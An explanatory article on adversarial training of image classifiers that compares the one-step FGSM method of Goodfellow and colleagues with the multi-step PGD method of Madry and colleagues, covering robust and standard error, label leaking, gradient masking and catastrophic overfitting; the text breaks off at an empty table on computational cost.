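# Adversarial training: the Goodfellow and Madry methods, and their cost in standard error

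## Adversarial examples, standard error and robust error

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. The goal is a model that still gives the right answer when an attacker changes its input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Two papers gave the method its main forms. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made it fast enough for regular use by computing each altered input in a single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) replaced the single step with a longer search, and most later work starts from this version.

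Adversarial training usually causes a model to make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary training does. Mądry and colleagues reported that one network for classifying small colour photographs got 12.7% of unaltered test images wrong after adversarial training, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually stored in image files as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The classifier (here always a neural network) combines these numbers with its weights θ, a much longer list of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for each possible label. It returns the label with the highest probability.

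The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a network with weights θ is on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%. Training uses the loss instead of the number of mistakes because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes that number, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The loss changes smoothly, so it does.

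The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Ordinary training computes how fast the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss changes with each number in the image. This is the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), and for the small colour picture it has 3,072 entries. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and one entry is +2, raising that colour value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the entry were −2, the attacker would lower the value to raise the loss.

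Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input with little extra work. So anyone who has the weights can work out which small changes to a picture raise the network's loss most. An attack by someone who knows the weights is called a white-box attack. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer, but raising it is still a sensible strategy.

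### Which changes count

With no limit on the changes, the attacker could just swap the cat for a dog. Every study therefore fixes a perturbation set, meaning all the changes δ that the attacker may make to an input. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ, with δ in the set, that the model misclassifies. The set nearly always consists of every change no larger than some number ε (epsilon), and "larger" needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a whole list of changes. Two norms are common:

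- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary geometric length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

A common setting is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. For a pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 3, red can range from 192 to 208, green from 92 to 108, and blue from 0 to 11, since colour values can't go below zero. The attacker may change all 3,072 values by the full amount at once. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes. With ε = 0.5 and colour values between 0 and 1, the attacker can change a single value by half its range or change every value by about 2.3 steps.

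Most of the experiments use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, limits perturbations to 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and to 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet.

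On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about 76 steps out of 255. This is a large change, but an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, and people can still read the digits after changes of roughly that size. An attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can reliably label.

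The choice of ε thus rests on a judgement that the correct label stays the same everywhere inside the set. The set also excludes many changes that preserve the label. For example, slightly rotating a photograph of a cat can change many colour values by far more than 8 steps, but the photograph still shows a cat. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small norm-limited changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. When a paper calls a model "robust", it helps to check which set and which ε it means.

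### The discovery, and a search that was too slow

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neural networks with excellent test results can misclassify images that differ only minutely from ones they classify correctly. On ImageNet, the altered images could look identical to the originals to people. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker without access to a network's weights can therefore train a separate network and alter images to fool it, and those images may also fool the original network.

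They found these images with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser. In the version that Wiyatno and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the change r that makes

c‖r‖₂ + L(θ, x + r, t)

as small as possible, while every value of x + r stays in the valid range. The left-hand term keeps the change small and the right-hand term pulls the network towards the wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between them. No single value of c is sure to produce a wrong answer, so the attacker has to repeat the search for several. It succeeds often, but it is "quite slow", in the words of *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

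Szegedy's group also tried to fix the problem by mixing adversarial examples into the training data, which improved the networks somewhat. But the network changes throughout training, so examples that fooled it earlier may not fool it later, and new ones must be generated continually. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so generating new examples for a single pass would take 50,000 separate searches, and training makes many passes. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, wrote that the amount of computation had made the idea impractical. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient per image.

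### Two ways of counting mistakes

Once an attacker is in the picture, a classifier has two error rates. The names in use here are those of Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, and *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) has the plainest formulas for classifiers with many labels:

standard error = Pr( f(x) ≠ y )

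robust error = Pr( some δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y )

Pr is the probability over images drawn from the same source as the data. Researchers estimate it as a share of the test images, which are not used in training. Many papers report accuracy instead, which is 100% minus the error, and call standard accuracy "clean" or "natural" accuracy.

Imagine a test set of ten images and a network that behaves as follows.

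| Test images | Answer on the unaltered image | Does some allowed change give a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | yes: no change at all will do |
| 2, 3, 4 | right | yes |
| 5 to 10 | right | no |

The standard error is 1 in 10, or 10%, and the robust error is 4 in 10, or 40%. Image 1 counts toward both because the perturbation set always includes making no change, so the attacker can leave alone an image that the network already gets wrong. Robust error can therefore never be lower than standard error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the standard error (image 1) and the boundary error, which is the share of images that the network gets right but that lie within ε of the point where its answer flips (images 2 to 4). At ε = 0 the boundary error is zero, so the standard and robust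 errors are equal.

### Attacks, proofs and empirical defences

The table was easy to fill in because the network is imaginary. For a real network, the last row is hard to fill in, because putting image 5 there requires knowing that no allowed change makes the network misclassify it. Even if pixel values change only in whole steps, the number of possible changes to a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 can have 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays feasible as the problem grows.

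So researchers run an attack and count how many images the network then misclassifies. Say the attack fools the network on images 2 and 3 but misses the change that would have worked on image 4. The measured robust error is then 30%, not 40%. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was too weak. Measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error (and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound). The gap can be large. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 and measured a robust error of 43.9% with the one-step FGSM, but 54.2% with twenty steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats small gradient steps and keeps the result inside the perturbation set.

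Certified methods give an upper bound on robust error. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within ε alters the network's answer on a particular image. It covers every attack of that size, including ones nobody has invented yet, but only on that one image, as *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses. Suppose a certifier finds proofs for images 5 to 9 but not for image 10. At most five of the ten images can then be vulnerable. The true robust error of 40% lies between the attack's 30% and the certifier's 50%. Certified figures often make a network look much less robust than it is, especially if it was not trained with certification in mind.

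Adversarial training is an empirical defence, which means that its support comes from failed attacks rather than a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) also distinguished empirical from provable defences, and called adversarial training the most successful empirical defence up to then. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still singles it out, and adds that builders of real systems adopt provable defences only selectively, since speed and everyday performance may matter more to them.

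Mądry and colleagues use the word "guarantee", which can mislead because the guarantee is conditional. If the loss is small for every allowed change to an input, no allowed change can fool the network. But PGD only searches for the worst change, and they acknowledge that it could miss isolated changes with a higher loss.

### The bargain

Adversarial training lowers robust error and usually raises standard error. In the ten-image example, suppose that after adversarial training the network gets two images wrong unaltered and three wrong under the best possible attack. Its robust error has fallen from 40% to 30%, but its standard error has doubled from 10% to 20%. If nobody attacks, the network is now worse. With these invented numbers, it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than half of its inputs come from an attacker who always finds a working change when one exists. Adversarial training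 could still be worthwhile when attacks are less frequent, because a mistake that an attacker chooses may do far more harm than a random one.

Adversarial training usually raises standard error, though Goodfellow and colleagues saw it fall slightly on MNIST. Studies commonly find an increase on CIFAR-10 and harder datasets, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between standard and robust error as hard to handle.

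The cost in standard error is easy to overlook because papers on new defences normally report standard and robust accuracy only for the defended model. *VanillaBench* (2026) objects that these two figures don't show how much standard accuracy the defence lost, because the figure for an undefended model is missing. The cost in standard error is the standard error of the adversarially trained model minus that of a model with the same architecture and data after standard training, which uses only unaltered inputs. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it is 7.9 percentage points.

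## Training on one-step adversarial examples: the Goodfellow method

Goodfellow and colleagues based the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that networks behave too much like linear functions, and that the output of a linear function with thousands of inputs can change a lot when every input changes slightly. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

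### Why tiny changes add up

Take a very simple classifier, which multiplies each colour value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. An attacker who adds a change δ shifts the score by w·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest shift by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, δ = ε sign(w). Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

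ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. Suppose m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, which is about 0.031. Changing one colour value by ε typically shifts the score by only 0.0003, but changing all of them shifts it by about 0.96, which is often enough to change the answer. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a score of 0.5 gives the correct label a probability of 62%. Lowering the score by 0.96 cuts that to 39%.

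Random changes of the same size have much less effect. If each value goes up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the standard deviation of the shift is εm√n, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the aligned shift. So a classifier can classify a noisy photograph correctly and still fail on an adversarial one. For an image with 100 times as many values, the aligned shift is 100 times larger and the random shift only 10 times larger, as long as the average weight stays the same.

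A neural network is not linear, but close to a given image its loss is approximately linear:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

The gradient now takes the place of w, so the best change under this approximation is

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so entries of +2 and +0.001 both raise their colour values by the full ε. Goodfellow and colleagues expected its linear approximation of the loss to work well because researchers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

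The attack worked on every kind of model reported in the paper. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On an ImageNet photograph, moving each colour value by about one step in 255 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents the success of such a crude attack as support for the linear explanation. The success shows that the gradient points in a harmful direction, but not that the loss stays close to linear all the way out to ε, and one-step training later failed in cases where the loss was not close to linear over that distance.

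### The exact worst case for logistic regression

Logistic regression applies the logistic function to a linear score, w·x + b, where b is a constant. FGSM is exact here. Write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1. The usual loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The product y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and the more confident the classifier, the larger it is. The worst allowed change lowers this product by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights (mn in the example above). The worst-case loss is therefore

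softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The formula printed in the paper misplaces y, so that y also multiplies ε‖w‖₁. Taken literally, the formula would have the attack lower the loss on every image with label −1. In the paper's experiment, the actual worst-case perturbation, FGSM at ε = 0.25, raised a logistic regression's error in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, a common technique that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. L1 weight decay has the same effect on the weights for every image, but ε‖w‖₁ is inside the softplus, so its effect is proportional to the softplus's slope. With ε‖w‖₁ = 0.96, the slope is 0.72 for an image on the decision boundary (a product of 0) and about 0.0001 for one that the classifier gets right by a wide margin (a product of 10).

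Unlike weight decay, adversarial training can stop shrinking the weights once the model's predictions have a safe margin. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on a maxout network's first layer left it with more than 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but didn't improve its test results. The margin doesn't always grow, however, and they warned that if a model is too simple to fit its data, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

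### The training loop

For deep networks, no formula gives the worst-case loss, so training has to generate altered images as it goes:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Compute the loss on the batch and its gradient with respect to each image.
3. Add ε times the sign of that gradient to each image.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
5. Change the weights slightly to lower a weighted average of the two losses.
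6. Repeat with the next batch, using the new weights to compute the new changes.

The weighted average in step 5 is

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout, which weighted unaltered and altered images equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try others. The loop takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training because each batch needs one gradient for the images and another for the weights. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, likewise count one epoch (one pass through the training images) of FGSM training as two ordinary epochs.

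Each weight update treats the altered images as fixed. The slope of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the update can't account for how the attack would change with the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks without this drawback, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient, but these improved the test results much less.

### Lower standard error on MNIST

The main experiment used a maxout network that already had dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Adversarial training lowered the network's standard error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or 10 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images.

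They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a standard error of 1.14%. They trained it adversarially five times, using the error on altered validation images to decide when to stop. Four runs reached a standard error of 0.77% and the fifth reached 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. Since two runs with the same setup can differ by six errors, the smaller network's 10 fewer errors are weak evidence by themselves. The larger network's reduction of about 36 errors is more convincing, though the new stopping rule may explain part of it.

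Adversarial training therefore reduced standard error on this dataset, by about 0.1 percentage points for the smaller network and 0.36 for the larger one. Goodfellow and colleagues presented it partly as a way to improve ordinary predictions.

Adversarial training also reduced the share of test images on which FGSM fooled the network, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks trained on images with random noise instead. For one, each pixel had ε added or subtracted at random. For the other, each pixel had a random amount between −ε and ε added. FGSM still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of images, respectively. This fits the linear argument, since random changes mostly cancel and rarely produce a difficult image for the network to learn from.

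But Goodfellow and colleagues measured robustness only with one-step attacks. An attack with several steps could cause more errors, so 17.9% is a lower bound on the robust error. The adversarially trained network also misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples they made on the original network.

### ImageNet and label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used one-step adversarial training on ImageNet with Inception v3, a large network. They altered half of each 32-image batch and gave each altered image 0.3 times the weight of an unaltered one, so altered images had about 23% of the total weight in the loss. They also drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that value. Their main attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label to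 which the network assigns the lowest probability.

Standard accuracy fell by 0.8 points, from 78.4% to 77.6%, and by 0.6 points in a deeper version of the network. Accuracy under the one-step attack at 16/255 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%.

Training on one-step examples lowered standard accuracy by 0.8 points but gave almost no protection against attacks that take many small steps. An attacker who has the weights can run these by computing a few more gradients. Against a repeated version of the least-likely-label attack at 16/255, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly and the ordinary one 0.7%. Against repeated FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.2% against 25.9%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but gained no robustness from it.

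A network trained with plain FGSM correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of images altered by FGSM at 8/255. Real robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, so the alterations must have made the images easier for the network to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the pattern of changes can carry information about the label. A network trained on thousands of such patterns can learn to recognise them. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took several steps. They recommended replacing the correct label with the network's own prediction when testing robustness. They also found that Goodfellow's MNIST network had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among the mistakes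 the attack caused.

### Gradient masking

Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on a smaller scale. Networks they trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to their multi-step attack, PGD. They blamed label leaking, in which the network can overfit to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. At smaller ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so training on FGSM examples is reasonable.

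One-step training can reach a low training loss in two ways. The loss can become low throughout the perturbation set, as intended, or only at the point where FGSM lands, because the gradient at x no longer leads to the harmful changes. In the second case, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but the gradient doesn't help find them. Suppose the loss peaks when the colour values have moved 4 steps and is low again at 8. FGSM jumps straight to 8 and finds a harmless image, while an attack that moves 2 steps at a time can stop near the peak. The training loss is low in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

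Mądry and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues with exposing important shortcomings of the one-step approach. That paper proposed ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool other, similar networks. The network in training can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients. The method is meant to defend against attackers who don't have the network's weights and must transfer examples from a substitute. Mądry and colleagues considered it ineffective against attackers who do have the weights, since PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

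### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2018 many researchers had given up on FGSM training. Wong and colleagues revisited it and found that it often works only for a while. A network that has been reasonably robust to PGD drops to 0% accuracy against it within a couple of epochs, even on its own training images, while remaining robust to FGSM. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

Collapse tends to improve accuracy on unaltered images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM. Over one span of 100 batches, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and its standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A surprisingly low standard error after one-step training can therefore be a sign that the defence has failed.

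Detecting the collapse takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop. With plain FGSM, this produced a network with 38.9% robust accuracy, though its standard accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended so early.

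The attack used to check robustness must be strong enough to detect a collapse. In Pan's experiments, robust accuracy rose to 86% when measured with a three-step attack, while the network was failing against a ten-step attack. Even the ten-step attack missed one collapse in a different set of runs, in which accuracy on the validation images stayed high while robustness on the test images vanished.

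### Random starts

Wong and colleagues got their idea for a repair from "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method by Ali Shafahi and colleagues. It trains on the same batch several times in a row and uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the altered images. It takes FGSM-sized steps and yet resists PGD. Wong and colleagues noticed that it starts each attack from the previous batch's changes, and suspected that what mattered was simply not starting from zero. Their version draws every δᵢ at random between −ε and ε, takes one step of size α along the sign of the gradient at x + δ, and clips any value that leaves the allowed range. (This α is a step size, unrelated to the weight in the mixed loss.)

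They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points:

| Training attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
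| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

They attribute the two zeros to a lack of variety in the training examples. Starting from the unaltered image, FGSM changes each value by exactly −ε, 0 or ε, so the network never trains on changes in between. A random start with a step of 16/255 has the same problem. The step moves even a change of −8/255 to +8/255, so after clipping every change is at the edge of the allowed range. With a step of 10/255, about three changes in eight stop short of the edge. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes did tend to lie further from the edge than they did for a robust network.

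Tramèr's group had also tried a random start before the FGSM step, but they moved each input value up or down by ε/2 at random, then took a step of ε/2. The total change to each value was therefore always −ε, 0 or ε. When Wong and colleagues repeated this on MNIST with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 35% and varied widely between runs. Wong's version averaged 86% and varied by less than one percentage point.

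Gradient masking could in principle also explain good results against PGD. To test for this, they trained small MNIST networks that a formal verifier could handle. At ε = 0.1, the verifier proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The verifier could not handle larger networks, so the CIFAR-10 results are based only on attacks.

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes on one graphics card. Mądry's original code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware, for a different network. Most of that difference came from changes other than the one-step attack. They also used a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same two techniques, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the single step made training a little under three times faster.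 Their claim that the one-step method is as effective as PGD training also needs qualifying. In the table, a longer run of PGD training gave 4.6 points more robust accuracy than the one-step method and 1.4 points less standard accuracy.

### Later remedies

Random starts make collapse less likely, but don't rule it out. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. It ended with 80.8% standard accuracy, 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

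Researchers have since proposed many other fixes, and *SORA* (2026) sorts some of them by strategy. Some add more randomness. For example, N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than ε and skips the clipping. Others adapt the step size during training, or start the attack from changes that worked earlier. GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points differ, which keeps the loss closer to linear and so makes the single step more accurate. LIET removes information about the label during training.

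Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented about twenty methods and trained them all for 100 epochs on the same network. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, are:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
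| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

All of these methods used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and tests that average as well. Plain FGSM scores above zero because Pan and Yao kept the network from each run that did best on validation images, usually one from before the collapse. Random-start FGSM had the most variable results of any method in this table, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. Pan and Yao helped invent LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

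The best one-step methods now come close to PGD training in robust accuracy, but their standard accuracy may be lower. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, LIET reached 26.6% robust accuracy and PGD training 26.9%, but their standard accuracies were 50.5% and 57.6%. Another one-step method, FGSM-PGI, which reuses earlier gradients to choose its starting point, reached 56.6% standard accuracy and 26.3% robust accuracy. So one-step training doesn't always lose much more standard accuracy than PGD training, but comparing only robust accuracy and training time wouldn't show when it does.

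### What causes the collapse

The collapse has no settled explanation, though recent work has described it in more detail. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that just before the collapse, the attack starts to produce a few "abnormal" examples whose loss is lower than that of the original image. The attack is supposed to raise the loss, so the one-step approximation has already failed for those images. Penalising such examples prevented collapse in that work's experiments. In the benchmark results that Pan reprints, however, a version of this remedy averaged only 8.7% robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The standard deviation was 11.7 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

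Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that someone plants in training images so that the network links it to a particular label. In their account, FGSM's changes become a weak version of such a pattern, and the network develops separate pathways for the pattern and the picture. As evidence, they found that collapsed networks classify FGSM-altered training images at least as accurately as unaltered ones, which is similar to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016. Retraining a collapsed network on unaltered images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return when FGSM training resumed. Penalizing weights that stray far from their layer's average had more lasting success.

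*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that before the collapse, the network uses features that several classes share, such as the wheels common to cars and trucks, and that afterwards it has lost almost all of them. The authors propose this loss as an underlying mechanism, but the two events happen together, so the measurement alone can't show which causes the other.

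Pan measured the network at points along a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. On this account, the weights collapse by drifting in directions that barely affect the training loss, not by reaching a better solution. Because the loss changes so little, training doesn't correct the drift. The running average lags behind the drift and stays robust for longer.

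This suggests resetting the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images drops more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added the reset to a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack. Pan calculates that four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the running average eventually drifts with the weights, leaving no robust network to return to.

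## Training on multi-step adversarial examples: the Madry method

One-step training can fail because it may lower the loss only at the points FGSM generates and leave it high elsewhere in the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues instead aimed for a network whose loss stays low under every allowed perturbation. They wrote this goal as an optimisation problem and approximated its solution by training on examples from a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

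### The min–max problem

The problem is to find the weights θ that minimise

ρ(θ) = E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the perturbation set and E is the average over images x and labels y from the data source. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The maximum takes one image and fixed weights, and picks the allowed change that raises the loss most. This is the attacker's problem. The average combines these worst-case losses into one number for the whole network, and the defender adjusts the weights to make that number as small as possible. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the maximum.

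Suppose an attacker has only three options for an image, and two networks have these losses:

| | No change | FGSM's change | Another allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Network B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Standard training uses only the first column, and FGSM training on altered images uses the second, so both favour A. The min–max problem compares the highest loss in each row, so it favours B. At a loss of 3.0, A gives the correct label a probability of 5%, while B never gives it less than about 55%.

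Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. Ruitong Huang and colleagues and Uri Shaham and colleagues had already applied a version to adversarial training, using one-step attacks because they believed the inner maximum was too hard to compute. Shaham's group also tested its networks only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Mądry's group pointed out that this can't be the real robust accuracy, since an attacker can turn every image grey at that ε.

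FGSM training approximates the same min–max problem by estimating the inner maximum with a single step. The estimate would be exact if the loss were linear in δ.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave unaltered and altered images equal weight in the loss. Mądry's group trained only on altered images, because the min–max problem has no separate term for unaltered ones. The attacker can choose to leave an image unchanged, so the worst-case loss on an image is never lower than its ordinary loss, and keeping the first low keeps the second low too. But lowering the ordinary loss brings no benefit if the worst-case loss stays the same, so network A's better result on the unaltered image makes no difference.

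Many later methods add the unaltered images back to training and minimize a weighted average of the losses on the unaltered and adversarial images. Xue, Wang and colleagues argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that this average does not give the best balance between standard and robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD approximates the inner maximum by taking many small FGSM-like steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. One round of training works as follows:

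1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Add a random change between −ε and ε to every colour value.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered images.
4. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Project the result back into the allowed set: clip each total change to between −ε and ε, and each colour value to the valid range of 0 to 255.
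6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, K.
7. Compute the loss on the final altered images with their original labels, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
8. Continue with the next batch and the new weights.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping each value separately. For an ℓ2 limit, the attacker shortens the whole list of changes to length ε if it is longer than that.

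On CIFAR-10, Mądry's group used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, measured on the 0–255 colour scale. Suppose a colour value of 100 starts with a random change of −5 and its gradient is positive at every step. The first six steps take the change to −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The seventh would take it to 9, so the projection clips it to 8, giving a final colour value of 108. If the original value had been 250, the change would have stopped at 5, because colour values can't exceed 255.

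FGSM would also have moved this value from 100 to 108, but in a single step. The two attacks give different results when the gradient changes sign along the way. If the loss peaks at a change of 4 and is low again at 8, FGSM overshoots the peak, while PGD reaches 3 after four steps and 5 after the fifth. The gradient is negative there, so PGD moves back to 3 on the sixth step and returns to 5 on the seventh, staying close to the peak. In a real image, all 3,072 values change at once, and each one's gradient depends on the values of the others.

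Seven steps of 2 cover 14, but the allowed range is 16 wide, so a value that starts at −8 can reach only 6. More steps or a second random start can find changes that the first run missed, but Mądry's group saw no benefit in running PGD several times per batch during training. Each image gets a new random start in the next epoch anyway.

### The cost in computation

Each gradient computation takes a forward pass through the network, which calculates the loss, and a backward pass, which calculates the derivatives. Standard training does this once per batch, while PGD training with K steps does it K times to alter the images and once more to update the weights.

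| Training method | Pairs of passes for the images | Pairs of passes for the weights | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
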